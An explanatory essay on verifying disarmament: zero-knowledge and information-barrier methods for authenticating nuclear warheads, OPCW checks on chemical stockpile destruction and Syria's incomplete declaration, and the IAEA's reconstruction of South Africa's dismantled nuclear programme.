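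But if the reference warhead is a fake, every copy of it will pass. The owner could also tamper with its stored fingerprint between inspections. The measurement must also detect any change the owner might make to a warhead. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* (Turturica and Iancu, 2023) distinguishes fakes made of the wrong materials from fakes that have the right materials in the wrong arrangement. Uranium is particularly hard to measure because other parts of the weapon easily absorb its weak gamma rays, so inspectors may have to fire neutrons or X-rays through the warhead to get a useful reading.

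Yan and Glaser report broad agreement that template tests suit a treaty with many warheads of the same type, while attribute tests suit a mixture of types. Both tests produce measurements that the inspector isn't allowed to see.

### A green light that both sides can trust

The traditional solution is an information barrier, a measuring system that hides its data and shows only an agreed result, such as a green light for a pass or a red light for a fail. The host (the country that owns the warhead) has to be sure that no other information gets out, for example through a hidden radio signal. The inspector needs evidence that the green light comes from a genuine measurement and that the host isn't secretly triggering it.

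The inspector's need to check the measuring device conflicts with the host's need to protect the warhead's design. The inspector would like to take the device apart after the test, but the host won't let her because it may then contain secrets. If the inspector supplies the device, the host has to worry that she has designed it to spy.

Philippe, Barak and Glaser note in *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification* that most projects assume the host will supply the inspection equipment. The host can then trust the equipment fairly easily, but the inspector will find it extremely difficult to trust. A paper in INMM's *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014), the proceedings of a workshop for nuclear materials specialists, explains how the host could cheat. It could alter a chip during design, manufacture,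 assembly or shipping, and make the change take effect only at a certain temperature. The chip would then work correctly whenever the inspector tested it.

Random selection helps the inspector catch tampering. Suppose the host brings ten circuit boards and has tampered with one. The inspector picks one board at random to use and takes the other nine apart, so there is a 90% chance that the bad board is among those she examines. But the paper also describes a way of altering the chemical make-up of transistors that no inspection could detect in 2014. If the host had done this to all ten boards, random selection wouldn't help.

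Governments have built several of these systems. Under the Trilateral Initiative of 1996–2002, Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked on verifying plutonium from weapons programmes. Russian scientists designed a device called AVNG with support from two American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore. It used neutron and gamma-ray measurements to check that an object contained plutonium, that the plutonium weighed more than 2 kg, and that its ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1.

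The device was still unfinished when the initiative ended. The two countries completed it under another agreement and demonstrated it at Sarov, Russia, in June 2009, using plutonium samples of several kilograms. The demonstration showed that former adversaries could build an information barrier together, but it came 13 years after the initiative began.

Russia and the United States had also considered attribute tests for plutonium entering Russia's Mayak storage site. Russia eventually decided to store plutonium there only after converting it into unclassified forms. That avoided the secrecy problem, but Yan and Glaser point out that inspectors could no longer tell whether the plutonium had come from warheads.

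The UK-Norway Initiative paired a nuclear-armed state with one that has no nuclear weapons. The teams designed an information barrier that used gamma rays to check for plutonium and its isotopes. They also worked on "managed access", ways to let inspectors into a sensitive site without exposing its secrets. For their trials they built a mock bomb called Odin, with radioactive cobalt and sodium in place of the plutonium. This let both teams discuss the measurements freely, but the trials didn't test the barrier on a real weapon.

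The INMM paper cites the British-Norwegian work as evidence that strong information barriers are possible, but says such a barrier probably would not convince "truly skeptical" hosts and inspectors. The UK and Norway also had less reason to cheat each other than Russia and the United States would.

Philippe and colleagues suggest reversing the usual arrangement by having the inspector supply a box that both sides use only once. The host operates it inside an enclosure that blocks radio signals and commits to the results, so that it can't change them later. The host then keeps the box and can take it apart before releasing the results. The inspector could still rig the box, for example to show green only for warheads with more than 3 kg of plutonium, so that each result would reveal secret information. The host would have to find the rigging before releasing the results.

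### A picture that comes out blank

Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a method in which nobody records the secret measurement. They borrowed the idea from zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

The INMM paper explains the idea with marbles. Alice has two cups that each contain 30 marbles, and she wants to prove to Bob that the numbers are equal without telling him what they are. She privately puts 70 marbles in each of two buckets. Bob decides which cup to pour into which bucket, then counts 100 marbles in each bucket. Alice would have filled the buckets to make the total 100 whatever the number in the cups, so Bob learns only that the cups match.

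If the cups contain 30 and 20 marbles, Alice can try to cheat by putting 70 in one bucket and 80 in the other. But Bob chooses which cup to pour into which bucket, so half the time he will find 90 marbles in one bucket and 110 in the other. Alice has a 1 in 32 chance of getting through five rounds, and about a 0.1% chance of getting through ten.

With warheads, neutrons take the place of marbles. The detectors are tubes of gel that contain tiny liquid droplets, and a neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble. The tubes keep their bubbles, so the host can preload them without electronics. The test then has four steps:

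1. The two sides agree on a total count, say 1,000 bubbles per detector, which is what the neutron source would produce with nothing in the way.
2. The host privately preloads two sets of detectors with the complement of the expected count. If a thick part of the warhead would let through enough neutrons to make 300 bubbles, the detector behind it gets 700.
3. The inspector decides which set to use with the reference warhead and which to use with the warhead under test.
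4. They fire neutrons through both warheads and count the bubbles. If the warheads and the preloads match, every detector shows about 1,000.

If the host has replaced part of the warhead with something that lets through enough neutrons to make 500 bubbles, the detector behind it will show about 1,200. As with the marbles, the host can prepare a second set of detectors to suit the fake, but half the time the inspector will put that set behind the wrong object.

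Random variation could reveal the secret. Neutron counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the average. If the host preloaded exactly 700 bubbles every time, only the other 300 would vary, with a standard deviation of √300, or about 17. An inspector who expected √1,000, or about 32, could notice the difference and work out the 300. The host therefore has to let the preload vary randomly too, which it can do by creating the bubbles with neutrons. The variances then add up to 700 + 300 = 1,000, whatever is inside the warhead.

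In the slightly different 2012 version, the host would give two sets of detectors the same random starting values, and the inspectors would subtract one result from the other. In simulations, Glaser and colleagues could detect the removal of 800 grams of plutonium, and its replacement with lead or plutonium dioxide.

Testing many warheads together is more efficient than repeating the test on two. Suppose the host presents one reference warhead and 25 others, one of which is fake, and prepares one of the 26 sets of detectors to match the fake. The inspector assigns the sets to the warheads at random, so the matching set has a 1 in 26 chance of going to the fake. The host therefore has about a 96% chance of being caught in a single round.

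The host would be no more likely to be caught if all 25 were fake. It would prepare 25 sets of detectors to suit the fakes and one to suit the reference, and it would escape detection only if that one set was used on the reference, which is again a 1 in 26 chance.

### Tests with cubes, foils and neutrons

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes a small version of such a system, tested with 2-inch cubes of aluminium and steel in place of a warhead. The team hid the cubes under an aluminium hood and placed seven bubble detectors behind them. They repeated each test ten times and added up the results, for an agreed total of 1,191 bubbles per detector.

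When the hidden cubes matched the reference, the counts varied randomly around the total, as expected. The researchers then tried four fakes and easily detected three, in which they had reversed the pattern, added a steel cube or removed one. The fourth, in which they had replaced one steel cube with aluminium, was harder to detect. A matching object would produce a deviation as large as this fake's about 1.3% of the time, so whether the fake failed the test would depend on the limit the two sides had agreed. Philippe and colleagues recommended a stricter test or more repetitions for changes that small.

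The experiment showed that preloading works, but it used no nuclear material and tested only one angle and one neutron energy. A real inspection would also have to allow for missed fakes. With ten objects and a 10% chance of missing a mismatch, the researchers calculate that a cheating host would escape detection 19% of the time. There is a 10% chance that the detectors happen to be placed where they hide the fake, and in the other 90% of cases there is a 10% chance that the inspection misses the mismatch. A second independent round would reduce the host's chance of escaping to about 4%.

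In 2016, Kemp and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed a method that also identifies isotopes. Fichtlscherer and colleagues, who include Kemp, describe how it works. An X-ray beam with energies of 2–9 million electronvolts passes through the warhead. Each isotope absorbs X-rays at its own energies, so fewer of those X-rays come out. The beam then hits a foil that contains the same isotopes, in amounts that only the host knows. The foil absorbs X-rays at those energies and emits new ones, which a detector measures as a single number.

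The inspector can't tell how much of the result comes from the warhead and how much from the foil. But if the reference warhead and the tested warhead give the same result with the same foil at several randomly chosen angles, she can conclude they match.

Using a single number also hides the object's shape. Ignoring the foil, the share of X-rays that reaches the detector is the average of e^(−d) over all the paths through the object, where d measures how much absorbing material lies on each path. Suppose half the beam crosses each side of an object. If d is 1 on both sides, 37% of the X-rays get through. If d is 2 on one side and 0 on the other, 57% get through, even though the total amount of material is the same. A single reading therefore doesn't reveal the total mass.

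Many readings might reveal more about the design. Fichtlscherer and colleagues developed a way to reconstruct simple, symmetrical objects from a limited number of noisy readings taken without a foil. The foil makes this harder in a real inspection. The host would still have a reason to limit the number of angles, while the inspector would want more angles to catch a fake.

Other researchers have replaced the X-rays with neutrons at energies that particular isotopes absorb. Hecla and Danagoulian (2018) simulated the method in *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena* and estimated that a measurement could take less than a second. Engel and Danagoulian (2019) tested it experimentally in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*. Inspectors could work out, at most, the combined contents of the warhead and a secret filter.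 If the total came to 6 kg of plutonium, they would know only that the warhead contained no more than 6 kg. Engel and Danagoulian calculate that a filter with 1–2 kg of weapons-grade plutonium would be enough to make such limits useless to a spy.

On Twitter, Kemp called his team's method "the first unspoofable warhead verification system". That may fairly describe the comparison between two objects, but all these methods still need a genuine warhead to compare with.

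### Who vouches for the first warhead?

In September 2014 a panel at Sandia examined the protocol that Glaser, Barak and Goldston had published in *Nature* that year. The panel's most serious objection, recorded in Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues' *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (2015), was that the test shows only that the objects are the same. If the host presented ten identical empty containers, all would pass. The inspector therefore needs a reference warhead she already believes is real, and it has to be present for every round of tests. Someone has to guard it between inspections, which brings back the custody problem the measurement was supposed to reduce.

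The panel also found that the comparison with cryptography breaks down quickly. In its example, Alice claims to know the prime factors of a huge number N. Calculating square roots modulo N (using remainders after division by N) is easy with the factors and extremely hard without them. Bob chooses a secret number W and sends Alice X = W². Alice chooses a random number R and sends back R² and XR². Bob then asks for the square root of one of them. An impostor could prepare an answer to either request but not both, so Bob would catch an impostor half the time.

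If Alice keeps passing, Bob knows that she can do something only a person with the factors can do. In the warhead test, the inspector has no equivalent of W. She chooses where the detectors go, but the host supplies everything else, and passing doesn't require the host to have a warhead. Cryptographers can also easily repeat their test thousands of times, while the panel thought that more than a few tens of measurements per warhead would be impractical. A zero-knowledge proof convinces only Bob, whereas countries that sign a treaty may want to convince the rest of the world.

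The usual answer to the reference problem is to let the inspector pick a warhead from a missile on active duty. A country that puts fakes on its missiles weakens its own defence, and it would have to do so before knowing which missile the inspector would choose. The panel replied that a suspicious country might still expect a planted fake, and suggested picking several warheads and comparing them. If half the missiles carried identical fakes, ten random picks would all be fake only about 1 time in 1,000, and any mixture of real and fake warheads would show up as a mismatch. Comparing warheads wouldn't reveal the fakes if every missile carried one, but then the country would have no working missile force.

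*Zero Knowledge Protocol* (2015), the panel's slides, raises the possibility of choosing some warheads for more intrusive tests, such as taking them apart and confirming that the explosive works. The inspector could then trust the remaining warheads more, because the host couldn't have known which ones she would test. The host would have to find a way to allow these tests without revealing the design.

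The panel's other main worry was that the test could leak information about the design. If the warhead is slightly out of position, its edges will show up in the picture. Even an error too small to see in one test could become visible after many. If the neutron source fails to switch on, the detectors will show the preload, which is a negative image of the warhead. The inspector would also like to see a fake warhead fail the test, to be sure the equipment works, but a failed test could reveal part of the design.

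Some of these problems have practical fixes. The panel suggested shuffling the detectors before counting the bubbles, so that the inspector sees whether any count is wrong but not where. In the version by Philippe and colleagues, both sides measure the neutron source independently, and the inspector can later clear the bubbles from some detectors and expose them again to check that they work. The host could also check for accidental leaks before revealing the results, provided it first commits to them. But if the host could withhold a bad result, the inspector's random choice would lose much of its value.

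### Warhead passports

These tests check the warheads the host presents, but they don't show how many others it has. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes a way for countries to exchange warhead records without revealing them all at once.

Each warhead would have a "passport" that records its location, status, repairs and eventual dismantlement. Whenever something changed, the owner would send the other country a commitment, which is a short code calculated from the new entry with a hash function. The code hides the entry, but the owner can't later claim it contained something different. The owner would add secret random data to the entry before hashing it, so that nobody could work out a warhead's location by trying every known base, as an attacker could with hashed Social Security numbers.

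Each entry also contains the code of the previous one, so nobody can rewrite an old entry without breaking the chain. The two countries don't trust each other's hash functions, so the system joins a code from an American function with one from a Russian function. A forger would have to defeat both functions.

With each commitment, the owner sends a zero-knowledge proof that the new entry follows the treaty's rules. For example, the rules might require a certain train journey to take 72 to 80 hours. If a blizzard delays the train by a day, the owner can't produce the normal proof and must declare and explain an exception. At agreed intervals, the other country can also ask the owner to reveal parts of entries it chooses, such as the location.

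In tests, a computer took about 33 minutes to produce each proof, after four minutes of preparation, and less than 25 milliseconds to check one. Perry and Zhukov estimate that 10,000 updates a day for 30 years would take up 22.3 GB of storage. But at the speed they measured, producing that many proofs would require about 260 such computers running continuously. They expect a different hash function would make the proofs much faster to produce, if both countries would accept it.

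The proofs show that the records are consistent and follow the rules, but not that they are true. If a country never creates a passport for a warhead, there is no commitment to challenge. Perry and Zhukov reply that both countries already keep careful databases, because losing track of a warhead would be dangerous and keeping a second, false set of records would be risky. They also expect satellites and spies to expose some lies. This is a reasonable argument against falsifying the whole database, but a weaker one against omitting from it ten warheads stored in a bunker.

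The system would be more useful alongside inspections, which Perry and Zhukov expect a treaty to need as well. An inspector could ask the owner to reveal which warheads were at a particular base, then go there and count them. The owner would have committed to the answer before knowing which base the inspector would choose.

### No treaty has used these methods

No arms control treaty has yet used any of these methods to confirm that a country dismantled a nuclear warhead. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) notes that American and Soviet or Russian agreements emphasised dismantling missiles and bombers instead. Since New START expired, no nuclear arms control treaty has been in force to which these methods could be added.

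Research continues without one. Perry and Zhukov's team showed a prototype of the passport system to the US State Department in 2023. More than 25 states belong to the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, which is developing inspection tools and has tested its procedures in exercises.

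## Destroying chemical weapons stockpiles and checking Syria's declaration

Chemical weapons are easier to inspect than nuclear warheads because a shell full of mustard agent contains few secrets that its owner still needs to protect. Inspectors can weigh the shell, sample its contents and watch workers destroy it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans these weapons and created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to check that member countries destroy theirs. By July 2023, OPCW inspectors had verified the destruction of every stockpile its members had declared. In May 2026, they found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions in Syria.

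### How a country destroys its stockpile

Suppose a country joins the Convention with 1,000 artillery shells in a bunker, each filled with mustard agent, a liquid that blisters the skin and lungs. The country has 30 days to declare them. The treaty's verification rules, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, require the total quantity of each chemical, the bunker's coordinates, a diagram of the site and a detailed inventory that includes empty munitions.

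Inspectors visit soon afterwards. They count the shells, check what is in them and can put seals on the bunker to detect any removals. They can then tell whether the declaration is correct, but not whether it is complete.

The country chooses how to destroy the shells, though it can't dump them at sea, bury them or burn them in an open pit. Before its plant starts work, it gives the OPCW detailed plans, and the two agree on how inspectors will monitor that plant, including which instruments they can read and where they can take samples. The OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of 41 member countries, must approve the arrangement.

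Inspectors can then stay at the plant for as long as it is destroying weapons and follow the shells from delivery to scrap metal. When the work is finished, the country has 30 days to certify that it has destroyed everything it declared, and the OPCW confirms this from its own observations. In ISO/IEC's terms, the country makes a first-party attestation, and a third party that watched the work confirms it.

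### When a chemical counts as destroyed

The Convention requires a process that converts the chemicals "in an essentially irreversible way" to a form unsuitable for making chemical weapons. It says "essentially" because a chemist with enough time and money could, in principle, rebuild many of these molecules from their fragments. The rule for shells and bombs is stricter, requiring the plant to make them permanently unusable, for example by cutting, crushing or melting them.

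Inspectors also have to follow the waste left after an agent such as mustard is destroyed. Hot water breaks mustard down mostly into thiodiglycol, which is far less toxic, but the Convention controls it because it is used to make mustard. The plant therefore has to treat the liquid again, for example by burning it or letting bacteria digest it. When the United States finished destroying its weapons, OPCW (2023) said it would keep monitoring the last two American plants, including the disposal of their waste.

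Plant operators decide when a batch is finished by measuring how much agent remains. Suppose a tank holds 1,000 kg of mustard and 19,000 kg of water, and the reaction destroys 99.9% of the mustard. The remaining 1 kg makes up 50 parts per million of the liquid. If the plant's limit is 1 part per million, the operators have to treat the batch for longer. Mustard is heavier than water and barely dissolves in it, so they also have to stir the tank before sampling. Otherwise, a sample from the top could miss droplets at the bottom. The limit depends on the process and on national rules, because the Convention doesn't set one numerical limit for every plant.

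Inspectors also need to know that no agent disappeared on the way to the tank, which they can check by comparing weights. Say each of the 1,000 shells should contain 5 kg of mustard, or 5,000 kg in all. Workers drain the shells and collect 4,700 kg. Old mustard thickens, so the other 300 kg may be stuck inside. If the drained shells weigh on average 0.3 kg more than clean ones, that explains the whole difference. If they weigh only 0.1 kg more, 200 kg is missing. The inspectors also test samples of the 4,700 kg to check that nobody has topped it up with something else. A furnace then burns off the residue, and the inspectors count the ruined casings.

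Weighing alone would not be enough to account for a large stockpile. The United States declared nearly 30,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*. A 0.1% error in the scales could have hidden the loss of almost 30 tonnes. Counting the munitions and watching the plant make such a loss much less likely, because a thief would have to get the agent past the inspectors.

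Workers at Blue Grass, Kentucky, destroyed the last declared munition on 7 July 2023 (OPCW, 2023). Inspectors had by then verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes. Russia had declared the largest stockpile, roughly 40,000 tonnes. The total covers only what members declared, and Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan were still outside the Convention.

### What Syria declared in 2013

In August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. American intelligence estimated that more than 1,000 people died, according to Infobae's *Siria comenzó a destruir armas químicas del régimen de Bashar al Asad* (2026). Bashar al-Assad's government blamed the rebels, but the United States threatened air strikes, and Syria joined the Convention that September under American and Russian pressure.

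Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*. The Trench's *Syria's CW declaration* noted at the time that this was a third more than people had assumed. A country with an even larger programme could declare more than outsiders expected and still hide some of it, so the high figure did not prove that the declaration was complete.

The civil war made it too dangerous to build a destruction plant in Syria, so ships took the chemicals out in 2014 and other countries destroyed them. The OPCW's findings on the declared programme differ a good deal from its findings on the declaration itself:

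| Claim | What inspectors established |
|---|---|
| The 27 declared production facilities are gone | They verified the destruction of all 27 |
| The declared chemicals removed in 2014 are gone | They verified the destruction of all of them |
| Other weapons that Syria declared are gone | They could not verify what had happened to some of them |
| Syria declared its whole programme | They never confirmed this, and later finds disproved it |

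The third row comes from OPCW (2024), a December statement that described concerns about weapons that Syria had declared "without any possibility" of verifying their fate. A country that says it used up or destroyed its bombs before inspectors arrived may be telling the truth, but the inspectors have nothing left to count. Inspectors in Iraq had faced a similar problem with missing records.

### Nineteen questions left open

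In 2014 the OPCW set up a Declaration Assessment Team to investigate gaps in Syria's declaration. By late 2020 the team had met Syrian officials more than 20 times without resolving all its questions, according to al-bab's *'Outstanding issues' fuel suspicion that Syria is hiding chemical weapons* (2020).

Some of the questions came from samples that inspectors took from several large containers in late 2020. They found a chemical warfare agent that Syria had never declared producing. Global Issues' *Nearly 8 years on, ‘gaps, inconsistencies, discrepancies’ remain over Syria* (2021) reports that the OPCW found Syria's explanations insufficient and opened a new issue. A trace like this is good evidence that the agent was once in the container, but inspectors can't tell from it whether Syria had made a few kilograms or many tonnes, or where the rest went.

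Other questions concerned missing munitions and places that Syria had left out of its declaration. Syria declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, but the OPCW has information suggesting that more than 100 others may have been involved. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), its report for May 2026, says the organisation has opened 26 issues since 2014 and resolved seven. The other 19 involve "large quantities" of agents and munitions that Syria may not have declared or that inspectors haven't verified.

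Attacks inside Syria were further evidence that the declaration was incomplete. A joint investigation by the OPCW and the United Nations concluded in 2017 that the government had released sarin in the town of Khan Shaykhun that April. Russia vetoed the renewal of the joint investigation, and in June 2018 the OPCW's members voted to have the organisation identify attackers itself. By January 2026 its team had issued five reports identifying the perpetrators in seven cases, according to Defence24. Arab News' *Assad forces injured 35 in 2016 chlorine attack* reports that the team blamed Assad's forces in one of them, an attack that injured 35 people. The OPCW also found that Islamic State had used mustard gas.

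The sarin attacks are stronger evidence of a hidden stockpile than the chlorine attacks. Water companies use chlorine, and a country has to declare it only if it is meant as a weapon. A government could therefore submit an accurate declaration and later turn an ordinary supply into a weapon. Sarin has no such everyday use, so a sarin attack by the government in 2017 meant that it had kept some sarin or its ingredients, or had made more.

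Syria consistently denied using chemical weapons. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave it 90 days to declare the facilities used for three attacks in March 2017, declare the weapons it still had and resolve the open issues. Syria did none of these things, and in April 2021 the members suspended some of its rights, including the right to vote.

### After the fall of Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government had fought him, so it had little reason to protect his secrets. Libya's new government had earlier reported chemical munitions that its predecessor hid. Syria's new authorities were willing to help, but according to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2025), they said they didn't know enough to identify what Assad's government had left undeclared.

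Inspectors began visiting suspected sites in March 2025. Samples from one site contained indicators of nerve agents. In August they sampled buried, rusting barrels, and laboratories found a chemical warfare agent. Further samples taken in January 2026 contained a second agent.

The search has been slow and sometimes dangerous. Air strikes on Damascus in July 2025 delayed a visit and hit a building beside the inspectors' hotel in which they had held meetings. Inspectors left Syria again in March 2026 because of threats in the region. By late May they had visited just over 20 of the 100 or more suspected locations. At that pace, visiting the rest would take nearly five more years.

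Delaying an inspection gives people time to move what is at the site. Syria's army is investigating how 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo after someone reported the site to the OPCW. A reported site has no chain of custody until inspectors have counted and sealed what is there.

The largest find came in May 2026, at several undeclared locations in the northern coastal and central areas. It included rockets of the type used at Ghouta, according to *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (UN News, 2026). *Syria says Assad-era chemical weapons remnants found* (Karabacak and Demir, 2026) reports that Syria counted 54 aerial bombs and 25 ground-launched munitions. The OPCW's own report gives the number of munitions only as "dozens", and also lists chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents.

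Syria then amended its declaration to add a production facility, two storage facilities, a chemical used to make nerve agents, and the empty munitions. Inspectors confirmed the new inventory, and in August they verified the destruction of 42 empty bombs. This was the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014. If Syria's count is right, 12 bombs and the 25 other munitions remained. In November the OPCW's new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, said a team had just identified equipment probably connected with making or using chemical weapons, according to SANA's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية تشيد بتعاون سوريا في تدمير أسلحة*.

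Destroying the finds quickly can make it harder to learn where they came from. In October 2025, the Executive Council decided to allow faster on-site destruction in exceptional cases, because old munitions can be dangerous to move. Plans for this destruction must preserve evidence of past attacks. An air strike on a suspected depot may destroy the weapons, but it can also burn the records and leave inspectors unable to tell what was there.

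Russia remains unconvinced, and its ambassador told the Security Council in September 2026 that the OPCW was politicising its work and that its only purpose was to find "so-called concealed elements" of the programme, according to The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026). The bombs and rockets are good evidence that the concealed elements were real. The ambassador's request for clear evidence about who did what is more reasonable, because a rocket in a warehouse doesn't show who fired a similar one in 2013. The new government also benefits from blaming Assad, which is one reason to have inspectors check its finds.

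In July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's rights, including its vote, although 19 issues were still open. The 2021 decision required Syria to complete all the required measures first, but in November 2025 the members let the Council take partial progress into account. This change seems fair to a government that is searching for weapons it didn't hide, but it means that restoring Syria's vote doesn't certify that its chemical weapons are gone.

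### The inspection nobody has requested

The Convention allows challenge inspections to find undeclared weapons. Under Article IX of OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, any member can demand an inspection of any place in another member's territory, and the other country can't refuse. The Executive Council can stop an abusive request within 12 hours by a three-quarters majority. The inspected country can limit what inspectors see to protect unrelated secrets, and it can take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site. Inspectors can monitor traffic leaving the site while they wait at the perimeter.

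No member has ever requested one. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) explains that the organization's staff can't start an investigation themselves.

Governments seldom give their reasons, but the likely drawbacks of demanding an inspection are easy to see. Suppose a government is 60% sure that a warehouse contains nerve agent, and thinks the owner has an even chance of moving or hiding it in time. The inspection then has a 30% chance of finding anything. The other 70% of the time, the accused country can announce that inspectors found nothing. The choice of warehouse may also reveal a spy or an intercepted message, and the accused country can retaliate by demanding an inspection of the accuser's military bases. Quiet talks are less risky, even if they take years.

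No country has requested a challenge inspection in almost 30 years. Defenders can still argue that the option deters cheating, since no country can be sure that its hidden depot is safe, but this argument is less persuasive than it was in 1997.

Other members had less need to request a challenge inspection in Syria, because a special 2013 decision already let inspectors visit sites that another member had identified. With either procedure, someone had to know which site to name. Inspectors found the bombs and rockets only after a new government gave them access and documents.

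## Verifying that South Africa, Iraq and Libya gave up their weapons programmes

A country that has destroyed all its chemical shells can fill new ones if it still has the factory, the recipe and the chemists. To verify that it has given up the whole programme, inspectors have to account for its materials, equipment, documents, sites and people. They can weigh uranium and check a machine tool against the supplier's invoice, but they can do little about an engineer who remembers how the bomb worked.

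International inspectors have tried to verify the end of a nuclear weapons programme in South Africa, Iraq and Libya. Kelley (2023), an American weapons engineer who took part in all three efforts, stresses in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* how little they had in common. South Africa invited the inspectors, while Iraq had lost a war and had to let them in. Libya gave up a failing programme after watching the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

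### South Africa dismantles its bombs first

South Africa built six nuclear devices and had the uranium core and some other parts for a seventh. In February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk ordered their dismantlement. Workers melted down the highly enriched uranium and returned the last of it to the country's Atomic Energy Corporation on 6 September 1991. Ten days later South Africa signed an IAEA safeguards agreement that required it to declare its nuclear material but not what the material had been for. Heinonen (2014), in *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, notes that the first inventory contained no reference to weapons.

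The IAEA therefore started checking whether the inventory was complete before South Africa had admitted to the programme that used much of the uranium. Its inspectors visited Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari Desert, where they saw a corrugated metal building and were told it was a store and workshop. At the Pelindaba nuclear centre they saw the disused Building 5000, which officials described as a general-purpose research facility. *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (IAEA, 1992) reported "no evidence" that the list of facilities was incomplete.

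A year later South Africa disclosed that it had dug two shafts at Vastrap for nuclear tests. *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* (Cochran, 1994) adds that the country probably first made nuclear weapons in Building 5000. The inspectors had visited both places without reporting a weapons programme at either. They might still have inferred the programme from the amount of uranium. One inspector recalled, in an interview recorded by PNNL, an American government laboratory, that South Africa had more uranium than its Safari research reactor could account for.

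De Klerk told parliament about the programme on 24 March 1993. Officials had finished destroying most of its classified documents the day before.

The inspectors then had to reconstruct the programme from what was left. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) describes how they interviewed the people who had run it, visited its sites and compared two sets of uranium records. Armscor, the state arms company that built most of the devices, had recorded the enriched uranium it received and returned, and its records matched the Atomic Energy Corporation's own accounts of the same transfers. The inspectors also compared the identification numbers on surviving weapon parts with the logbooks Armscor had kept while building the devices.

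Other records were much worse. The lists of dismantled parts were short and handwritten, and nobody had kept one for the first device, which South Africa had built for a possible demonstration test. The staff had also kept no records of the natural and depleted uranium used in experiments, because they regarded it as ordinary metal.

The inspectors did watch workers fill the test shafts with sand and plugs of reinforced concrete in July 1993. The two sides had agreed that a shaft was useless once reopening it would be harder or more expensive than digging a new one. The team applied a similar test to weapon parts. It counted a part as destroyed if nobody could measure its critical dimensions or recognise its function, or if restoring it would be no faster or cheaper than making a new one. This definition is sensible for a weapons programme, because a country that can build a new part doesn't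 need the old one.

The team also recommended destroying the remaining design records after three months, which would help stop the designs from spreading but would leave later inspectors with less to check. The IAEA then lost most of its own daily records of the visits. Kelley (2020), in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme*, reports that some turned up in 2008, but a file clerk destroyed them. There was no second set, because the agency hadn't shared the detailed findings with member states.

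### The uranium that didn't add up

To check that South Africa had declared all its highly enriched uranium, the inspectors needed to know how much it had made. Natural uranium contains 0.711% uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb needs. An enrichment plant concentrates this isotope in one stream and leaves a much larger stream of depleted uranium, known as tails. Whatever uranium-235 is missing from the tails should be in the enriched product, so roughly:

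Uranium-235 in the product = (0.711% − t) × T

Here T is the mass of the tails and t is the share of uranium-235 still in them. Cochran used South African figures of 370,643 kg for T and an average of 0.456% for t. These values give about 945 kg. That is an upper limit on the uranium-235 in the highly enriched product, because some of the tails came from starting up the plant and from making less enriched fuel.

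The weak point in this sum is t. The operators had measured their valuable product carefully, but they hadn't accurately weighed or analysed the tails, which were in about 600 cylinders and contained anywhere from 0.2% to 0.6% uranium-235. The standard error of the average was 0.071 percentage points, which amounts to 263 kg of uranium-235 across 370,643 kg of tails. In another oral history, PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a participant says that no such balance was possible.

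The inspectors attempted the balance and found an "apparent discrepancy", but neither of the agency's reports gives its size in kilograms. South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation said publicly that the statistical uncertainty was 526 kg (two standard errors), more than five times the discrepancy. From this, Cochran inferred that the declared uranium-235 fell short of the calculated amount by less than 105 kg and probably more than 88 kg.

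According to *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (Albright, 2015), the seven cores contained about 385 kg of highly enriched uranium, or 55 kg each. At an enrichment of roughly 87%, each core held about 48 kg of uranium-235, so the gap would have been enough for about two more bombs. However, an error of less than 0.03 percentage points in t would explain the entire gap.

The inspectors therefore worked out how much the plant could have produced instead. They went through thousands of operating records covering shutdowns, chemical losses and, for the years since 1980, electricity use. Any secret production would have had to happen while the plant was running and had enough electricity. This work also helped explain the first discrepancy, which shrank substantially.

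In September 1993 the IAEA found it "reasonable to conclude" that the plant could have produced amounts consistent with those declared. It also found "no indication to suggest" that any sensitive parts of the programme remained, apart from those rendered useless or converted to peaceful or commercial use. The agency didn't claim to have accounted for every kilogram.

I put more weight on the operating records than on the balance, which could have missed two bombs' worth of uranium. To fake the records, South Africa would have had to keep thousands of entries consistent over 15 years, and most of them dated from before it knew anyone would inspect them. It also let the inspectors go wherever they asked, though it refused to discuss its foreign suppliers or military delivery systems.

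Accounting for South Africa's uranium took much longer than dismantling its bombs. Inspectors spent years measuring traces of uranium in thousands of waste drums, and the results slightly increased the declared stock. The IAEA first included South Africa in its "broader conclusion" about peaceful use in 2010, almost two decades after the country dismantled its last bomb.

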